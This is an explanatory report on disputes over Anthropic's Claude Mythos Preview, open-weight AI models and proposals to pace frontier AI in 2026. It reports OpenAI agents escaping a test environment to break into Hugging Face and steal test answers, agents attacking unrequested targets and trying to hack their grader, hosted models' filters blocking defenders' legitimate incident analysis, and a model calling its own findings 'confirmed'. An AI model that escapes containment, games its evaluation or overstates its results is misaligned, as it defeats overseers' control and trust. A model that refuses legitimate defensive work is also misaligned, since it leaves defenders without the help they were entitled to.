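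Some skeptics drew stronger conclusions from Fort's work than it could support. Newport reported that the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, had found that small models recovered "much of the same analysis". Newport then listed Fort's experiment as a further finding. The Hugging Face quotation matches Fort's text almost word for word, so Newport probably counted one experiment twice. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* was more careful. It said the replications challenged the idea that only Mythos could do this work, not the model's overall performance.

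### Danger, or a shortage of chips?

Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely and was presenting a shortage as a precaution. An online summary, *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, says the Financial Times reported that such shortages were delaying a wider release. The model's price is consistent with a shortage. Participants who used up their free credits would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote, which Fort described as several times the price of Opus 4.6.

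But a company with too few chips can raise its price, cap each customer's use or keep a waiting list. It doesn't need to choose customers based on whether they maintain critical software, or to give away $100 million of usage. Anthropic said, and repeated in May, that it withheld the model because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

Anthropic's later behaviour offers some support for this. Glasswing grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In October Anthropic began offering its most capable models to vetted security professionals in three tiers, with fewer automatic blocks on hacking requests. Sorting users by profession is a sensible way to limit misuse, but it does little to save chips. But this evidence is from October, and in April Anthropic could have had both motives. A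 chip shortage would also have meant that it gave up less by withholding the model.

### One accepted vulnerability in curl

Maintainers could test the model more directly. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations. The Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega project, which handled access for open source developers, offered him the model. He signed a contract and waited for weeks without getting access. Eventually someone who already had access ran a scan for him, and the report reached the curl project on 6 May.

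The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code, and its report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg found the word amusing because the model itself had confirmed them. His security team spent several hours on the list and accepted one low-severity vulnerability, to be published with curl's next release in late June. Three others were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The team judged the fifth to be a bug with no security significance. The report also clearly described about twenty non-security bugs, with very few false positives.

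Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no sign that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools curl had used before. He was dismissing Anthropic's claim to be far ahead of other companies, but he still thought AI was good at finding flaws. In the same post he wrote that AI tools are significantly better at this than any traditional code analyser, and that projects which don't use them are leaving an opening for attackers.

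It was hard for any new tool to stand out on curl because other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had already found the easier flaws. Those tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more CVEs. The scan also used a different method from Anthropic's. Copies of the model read the source code and checked each finding by rereading the code, apparently without running curl to see whether an attack worked. Stenberg acknowledged that the model might do much better on other projects.

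### Hundreds of fixes in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a very different experience. It began in February, when Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search the browser and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs, 14 of them for high-severity flaws, and most of the other reports did not concern security, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Carlini and colleagues describe all 112 as "true positives", which is correct only if the term covers any real bug, not just vulnerabilities.

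The April result was much larger. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Holley considered the model as capable as the world's best security researchers, but had not seen it find anything an elite human could not have found.

Two weeks later, Mozilla's engineers reported in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that they had rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. They also published 12 sample reports, including one on a 20-year-old flaw, months earlier than they normally would so that other specialists could judge their quality. Mozilla had typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla was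 collaborating with Anthropic and had early access to the model, so it was not a neutral source. But it also had to fix whatever the model found, and it would have had little reason to put so many people to work on flaws that weren't real.

The number of CVEs is a poor guide to how many flaws a model has found. Firefox 150 had far fewer CVEs than bugs, because Mozilla groups bugs that it finds internally under shared entries. Three of these entries covered 316 bugs, some of which were found by other methods.

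Mozilla also generally doesn't test whether a highly rated bug can be turned into a working attack. It rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause and assumes that an attacker could exploit them with enough effort. Most single flaws would not be enough to compromise Firefox, since an attacker also has to get past the sandbox. In the logs, Mozilla's engineers saw the model try many times to escape by a route that had worked for human researchers. It failed each time because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

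A better model explains only part of the jump from 22 bugs to 271. Between the two counts, Mozilla built its own harness, the software that assigns code to a model, lets it run tests and checks what it finds. Mozilla was already finding many unknown flaws using that harness with Opus 4.6. It credits both the harness and the models, and says that a stronger model improved every stage of the work. But it did not report results for both models on the same code with the same budget, so the two effects can't be separated. Mozilla's experience gives some support to Fort's argument about the importance of the surrounding system, though his test of small models could not establish it.

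### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, which did not depend on Anthropic's counts or anyone's severity ratings. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

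AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems, although it got stuck in a part that involved ordinary office computing.

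These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access to them. This conclusion is narrower than Anthropic's warning about the world's critical software, but the capability is still serious, and AISI measured it without having to trust Anthropic.

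Willison (2026), an independent developer, thought the results supported Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities. He also cited Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more AISI spent on tokens. If that continues, defenders will have to outspend attackers on finding flaws in a system.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, and it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5 was close enough behind that Mythos Preview was not an outlier. AISI had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both models substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

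### Which claims held up

By late 2026 there was little doubt that Mythos Preview could find many real flaws. Besides Mozilla's results, a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical, and 90.6% proved valid.

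The model's severity ratings held up less well. Reviewers confirmed 1,094 of those findings as high or critical, 62.4% of the total and about 69% of the valid ones, well short of what the 89% agreement in April had suggested. By September, Anthropic's public disclosure ledger also included some maintainers' ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws with maintainer ratings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Whether a finding is valid may also depend on who is judging. An outside tester could reproduce the behaviour behind curl's three false positives and count each as a flaw, while a maintainer would know that the documentation already covers it.

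The head start also helped defenders less than Anthropic had hoped. Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that, as of 22 May, the company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open source projects and knew of only 97 repairs. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design the fixes. Many repairs were still to come, but a delay helps only to the extent that developers can use it to fix flaws.

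The evidence for Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models varies by task. In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, it found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits and well ahead of GPT-5.5, but that its advantage at finding flaws was unclear because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time. Fort later claimed in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's system matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws while using widely available models. A lead of seven months would also support Anthropic's prediction that others would soon catch up. Nobody can say how much harm a general release in April would have done.

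Few skeptics have described changing their minds, but the results that impressed them most seem to have come from people who had to fix the code. Mozilla's engineers recalled that AI-written security reports had mostly been "unwanted slop" just a few months earlier. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) treated the Firefox figures as important new data in the argument over hype. The security expert Bruce Schneier called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Tools other than Mythos had already convinced Stenberg that AI could find flaws.

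This did not convince them that Anthropic's model was exceptional. In June, Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He was glad that the project had found flaws, but he thought Anthropic's data looked suspicious and objected that the company was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Mozilla had released its fixes along with its number, and soon afterwards it published sample bug reports that other engineers could read.

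## Why do many open source developers see the warnings as a threat?

Developers can accept a warning and still fear the policy that may follow from it. If a model's abilities make it dangerous, a government may decide that nobody should publish such a model, and many developers depend on published ones. In July 2026, Mozilla signed a public letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Three months earlier, it had credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Mozilla had seen that AI could find dangerous flaws, so it can hardly have signed because it doubted Anthropic's warning about hacking.

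### What developers could lose

People who download a model control it in ways that customers of a hosted service do not. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source software, notes in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that a team can keep its data on its own machines, stay on one version, train the model further for a particular task, and run it offline. The Initiative's director, O'Brien (2026), in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, expected any restriction to hurt startups and small teams before it hurt the big labs. Some developers also expected restrictions to spread from strong models to the software that trains them.

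By summer these fears had become concrete. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Officials were soon reportedly considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order on open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who once advised the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

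Developers could also lose security tools when they most need them. That month, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to steal the answers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff asked hosted AI models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let the team work "without asking anyone’s permission".

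A lab could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But then the lab decides who counts as a defender, and a small project may wait for weeks, as curl did, or never qualify. By July the government seemed to be involved in these choices too. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that officials had begun deciding which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

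### Three documents in five days

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal technique that officials should not confuse with theft. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

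OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic had not. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration, wrote of Anthropic, "They won’t stop until they kneecap open source".

Anthropic replied on 27 July with *Our position on open-weights models*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Stopping American businesses from using the models, he argued, would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted the United States to keep powerful chips out of China, deter industrial-scale distillation, and require safety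 tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt.

The third document, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July. Its signers were employees of frontier AI companies who feared that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such research. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day of release, when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,300 by early August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

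Amodei and the signers of the 24 July letter agreed on more than their public dispute suggested. Both thought that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and both wanted targeted rules on distillation. But the signers also thought that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases and wanted tests to settle both questions.

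They also disagreed about when to act. The letter's signers wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted mandatory testing to catch dangers before a model comes out. His post does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. A closed model might still go on sale behind filters and account checks, but an open one can't rely on either. Failing the same test could mean that one company has to restrict its product and another can't publish its model at all. An open source developer could therefore believe everything Amodei wrote about bans and still see mandatory testing as a threat.

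The lab employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, does not mention open weights, and a person could consistently support both it and the 24 July letter. OpenAI signed the letter and endorsed the statement, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But a slowdown would achieve little if other developers kept publishing frontier models, so a workable pacing system would probably have to cover them too. OpenAI seemed to recognise this when it offered to develop the tools "alongside other labs and the open-source community". Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, worried that such a system could make the leading companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Scott was also unhappy with the 24 July letter, seeing it as a way to embed the industry's products throughout public life.

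The US government's first move was milder than many developers had feared. On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for reviewing new models. The framework exempted open-weight models from US companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the review is voluntary and would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open models that made a breakthrough might have to be reviewed later. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell exactly which models it covered.

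### Who profits from open and closed models

Nearly everybody in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run AI models, so it gains from each additional model, open or closed. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia, which could leave users of open models as Nvidia's main customers. Amodei's proposal on chip exports would also limit where Nvidia could sell. Replit, another signer, builds products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese competition could push prices down.

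Anthropic and OpenAI make money by selling access to models that nobody else can run. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that plentiful open models could reduce their profit margins. Anthropic also had a more direct grievance, because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by its sales. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared that officials would decide which models it could offer, after it had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6.

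Non-profit groups have financial ties too. The Open Source Initiative's sponsors include Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, and all three parent companies signed the letter. Mozilla has built its AI strategy around open source.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), argued that the dispute was about who would capture the value of AI. By Mozilla's figures, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the revenue. He said the loudest safety arguments had arrived around the time models became cheap, though he did not take this as evidence of a conspiracy. The timing is a weak point in his case because, as he recalled, Amodei had told Congress three years earlier that advanced open source AI was on a "very dangerous path", well before Kimi K3 threatened any company's sales.

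Both sides have conflicts of interest, so statements that go against a speaker's interest are more informative. Amodei rejected a ban that would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, and the letter's signers acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

### Many reviewers and no single gatekeeper

Open source developers have long argued that software is safer when anybody can read it, because more people can find and fix its flaws. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) extends this argument to AI. If many people can examine a model, they can discover how it misbehaves, develop safeguards and share them. The Foundation also maintains that transparency has repeatedly proved more secure than relying on attackers not knowing how a system works.

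The record of open source software supports a weaker version of this claim. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that nobody had reported in 27 years, even though the code was public throughout. Publishing code lets people look for flaws but doesn't ensure that anyone does. Because the code was public, Anthropic could search it without asking permission, and outsiders could inspect the repair.

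The argument against obscurity applies less well to a withheld model. A company that hides a flaw in its product leaves its customers exposed and hopes attackers won't notice, whereas a lab that withholds a hacking model keeps a tool from attackers, which can work until they have something equally good. But secrecy also hides the lab's own failures. The July letter's signers noted that outsiders may not be able to tell when a closed system has failed, and Hugging Face found the OpenAI models' intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

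The other main worry is concentration of power. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* describes a future in which people rent their intelligence from a landlord who can change the terms at any time. The June shutdown was an early example, since one government order to one company cut off everybody who relied on Fable 5. Roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Anthropic had also objected that similar capabilities were widely available elsewhere. The Next Web pointed out that supporters of open weights were making much the same argument in July. Anthropic's position was still coherent, because it had wanted to keep selling a model it controlled, not to give the weights away.

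The Open Source Initiative adds that if the United States banned Chinese models, researchers elsewhere would keep studying and improving them, while American security specialists would lose the chance to examine models the rest of the world was using.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A lab that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and receive, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters or account checks, and can train it further until it stops refusing. If the developer later discovers a danger, it cannot withdraw downloaded copies or force anyone to install a safer version.

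Amodei's strongest example is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders, and waiting for a demonstrated harm would mean waiting for an outbreak.

Krikorian replied that a lab's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. But an attacker can become a customer by opening an account, and a lab that notices can close it. Closing the account achieves little, however, if the attacker can download an equally capable model. The value of withholding weights therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the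 American frontier. That may be enough time to repair the most urgent software flaws, but not to develop a biological defence that takes years.

The Open Source Initiative also cited research that found no sign that open-weight models are easier to misuse than closed ones. It had already used that research in an earlier submission to the White House, so the findings can't cover models as strong as Kimi K3. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), who also support openness, wrote in *Position* that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because volunteers and underfunded organisations cannot reliably pay for continuing safety work.

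Both supporters and critics of open models can cite the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had kept the weights of the attacking models private, but they still escaped from its test environment, and the defenders then needed an open model to investigate. However, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the attacking models was an unreleased prototype, which OpenAI could deactivate afterwards. OpenAI could not have done that if thousands of people had downloaded the model.

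Legal writers have proposed rules that don't assume either openness or secrecy is safe. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It preferred rules based on a model's capability and risk. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, went further, arguing that open generative AI should meet the same legal standards as closed systems, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. That exception would not help the startups that the Open Source Initiative worries about.

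### How far model weights resemble source code

The July letter opens with the open source pioneers of the 1980s. In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons*, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, similarly compares the dispute over open models with the one over open source software in the 1990s. The comparison holds for much of what developers do every day. They can copy, run, change and share weights, as they can source code, without the original developer's help. Anyone can also repeat a test on exactly the same version, which is rarely possible with a hosted model.

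But weights are harder to understand than source code. A programmer can read a line of code, see what it does and often find out why somebody wrote it, whereas weights are billions of numbers. Tan and colleagues point out that outside researchers often lack the training data, the details of how the developer chose it, and the procedures that shaped the model's behaviour. Researchers can see what the model does but often can't explain why, or verify the developer's claims about its safety. Even with all the data and procedures, very few people could rebuild a large model from scratch, because it would take thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

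Open models also have weaker legal protection than open source software. Much of that software uses the GPL, a licence that requires anybody who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Stasenko (2026), who runs a company that makes open models, wrote in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* that "there is no GPL for weights" and described most capable open-weight models as corporate releases with a permissive licence attached. A company that releases such a model can keep its next one closed. The Open Source Initiative has a definition of open source AI, but OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) found that the definition had not gained support and that people increasingly spoke of "open weight" models instead.

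The biggest difference between programs and published models is in how repairs work. When reviewers find a flaw in a program, its users have a reason to install the fix because the flaw could harm them. But when reviewers find that a published model can help make a weapon, anyone who wants to use it for that will keep the old version. Public review can still improve later models and warn defenders, but it can't remove the ability from copies that people already have. The analogy therefore works best for ordinary defects, such as biased answers or a tendency to leak private data, and worst for the dangers that the labs warn about most.

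### How open source communities decide whom to trust

Open source developers have working habits that reduce how much they need to trust one another. A contributor proposes a change in public, where others can read it, run it and object to it. A maintainer's reputation rests largely on a visible record of decisions about such changes. People who lose confidence in a project's leaders can usually copy the code and continue without them. Machine-learning researchers have similar expectations. Tan and colleagues describe how researchers in the field routinely release code and models with their papers so that others can reproduce the results.

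When a lab warns about the risks of a model it has withheld, open source developers can't test the claim by running the model, as they usually would, so they have to rely on the lab's reputation. Access to a hosted model only partly solves this. Tan and colleagues note that researchers often cannot verify which version they have or whether it behaves the same way in ordinary use, and that the company may monitor their work or cut them off.

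When a lab chooses who gets access, its partners have the best evidence, and everyone else has to argue about their reports. Even if the partners are well chosen, an outside developer can't tell whether people with different skills or fewer ties to the lab would have reached the same conclusions. Skeptics inside the group may also be under contracts that limit what they can say.

Open source maintainers also keep some secrets when they practise responsible disclosure, but this secrecy normally covers one flaw and has an expected end. Once the repair is out, other developers can read the changed code and judge whether the flaw was as serious as the maintainers thought. Anthropic likewise promised that, after repairs, it would publish details of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. It made no such promise about the model's weights, so outsiders could eventually check what the model had found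 but might never be able to repeat the search.

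## Are the warnings marketing, or an attempt to shape regulation?

Critics accuse labs of issuing warnings for at least four reasons: to advertise their models, to distract people from harms AI is already causing, to invite rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and to build a reputation for caution that excuses conduct people would otherwise object to. Critics often make these accusations together, but each needs different evidence. For example, proof that a safety law would ruin startups wouldn't show that warnings sell subscriptions.

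### The calls for a slowdown

All four accusations grew louder in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, who had joined Anthropic four months earlier, resigned in a thread on X and called for a pause in AI development. Less than three weeks later, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reported that the thread had 173 million views.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted outside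 evaluators to work inside every frontier lab, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek wider agreements, including with China. Anthropic immediately committed to having outside evaluators work inside its own lab.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. But President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, and David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science and technology advisers, said "this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

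Amodei tried again on 30 November, after elections that will give Democrats control of Congress in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a system for pacing development as a whole. He still opposed a general pause. The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

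Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal that day for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Michael Parekh, who writes about AI for investors, pointed out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that the proposal specified no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

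### Does danger sell?

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses AI companies of using warnings as advertising. In his letter *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he writes that much of the hype about danger comes from leading companies that want to make their technology "seem extraordinarily powerful", for example by comparing it to nuclear weapons.

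The labs had a financial interest in public favour in September. Experts told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking that favour just when they needed fresh capital before their share offerings. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. In a newsletter about that article, Karpf wrote that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (its initial public offering).

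Anthropic's shares, which were trading by late November, had earlier fallen below their offering price of $83, but they rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of Amodei's second essay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). This is weak evidence that warnings raise share prices, because prices move for many reasons and the essay also contained a legislative plan and a training delay. Anthropic had also already sold the shares in the offering, although anyone who still held some had an interest in the price.

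Ng's letter also contains the best reason to doubt that fear is good advertising. He wrote it because surveys had found that Americans distrust AI. In one, by the public relations firm Edelman, 49% of people in the United States rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it. Ng thinks that this distrust slows adoption, blocks projects such as data centres and encourages hostile laws, and that hype about danger has contributed to it. A single company could still benefit from fear, because its customers would admire it while the whole industry shared the distrust, but a lab as large as Anthropic would face much of that distrust itself.

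The accusation of marketing fits some warnings better than others. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo nearly all human hackers, it was also describing an impressive product. A warning about loss of control is a worse advertisement. In September Amodei wrote that AI agents had ignored the limits of their task and tried to hack the system grading them, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. That would worry a business deciding whether to give such agents access to its servers.

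### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made a careful version of the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024). The paper argued that focusing on whether models might help someone build biological or nuclear weapons had obscured how armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and targeting. Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI team leader who made a similar complaint in September, thought talk of unproven threats put Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position.

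In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) blamed the press more than the labs. He argued that the coverage distracted from a deadlier problem, which is that US regulators no longer function. He noticed that "corruption" and "deregulation" hardly appeared in the stories about Coxon. But he accepted one of the labs' warnings, writing that automated hacking had reached a frightening new scale and speed.

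Researchers can test this accusation. If talk of extinction displaces other worries, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias or misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

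Those experiments measured what people worry about soon after reading a few headlines. They can't show what happens to newspaper space or legislative time, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry. The autumn offers a rough check. Extinction dominated AI coverage for much of September, yet in November governors who had campaigned for tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh. Voters evidently hadn't forgotten a present harm, though nobody knows how they would have voted if extinction had received less coverage.

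The two subjects are also hard to separate. The Associated Press included uncontrolled hacking incidents among the issues that the companies' rhetoric pushed aside, but one such incident, the attack on Hugging Face, was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. The complaint is stronger for military AI and the environmental effects of data centres, which neither reason covered.

### What the rules would cost large and small companies

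Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". In remarks that VandeHei and Allen quote, he argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab with a single family of models. He wrote that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

The economic argument that regulation can favor large labs is sound, within limits. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. The startup would probably give up, leaving the lab with one fewer competitor.

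But the startup pays only if the law covers it. Amodei's outline applies to frontier companies, and in July he had suggested exempting less capable models. California's SB 53 applies only above a threshold of computing power. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives imposed its duties on "large developers", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A custom model that answers an insurer's emails would fall outside rules like these, unless it was adapted from a frontier model and the law treated every adaptation as a new frontier model. In that case, Sacks would have a strong argument. Lawmakers could also narrow the exemptions, because some safety advocates worry about small models too, especially open-weight ones.

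A company that is nearly at the frontier is in a different position from a small startup. Amodei has published an outline rather than a bill, so the costs below are inferences from how each rule would work:

| Proposal | A leading lab | A smaller company approaching the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, including for models used only inside the lab | Modest cost compared with revenue | Similar work, paid for from fewer sales |
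| Official testing, with power to block training or release | Could lose one model among several | Could lose its only model |
| Evaluators with staff-like access | Outsiders see its secrets | Outsiders see its secrets, and it has fewer staff to assist them |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Loses the most, because it has the strongest model to use | Loses less, and may gain time to catch up |
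| Safety requirements that rise with capability | Has to meet them first | Has to meet them later, perhaps with less money |

Sacks's argument fits the first three proposals well but not the proposed delay, because a lab that only wanted to hold back weaker rivals would not ask the government to delay the use of the strongest models. Still, a leading lab could benefit from limits that bind every lab, since no rival could then overtake it by being less careful. In September Amodei described this as an attraction of the plan, writing that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Parekh notes that Amodei also came to prefer capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. Capability thresholds are more convenient for a lab that is good at safety work.

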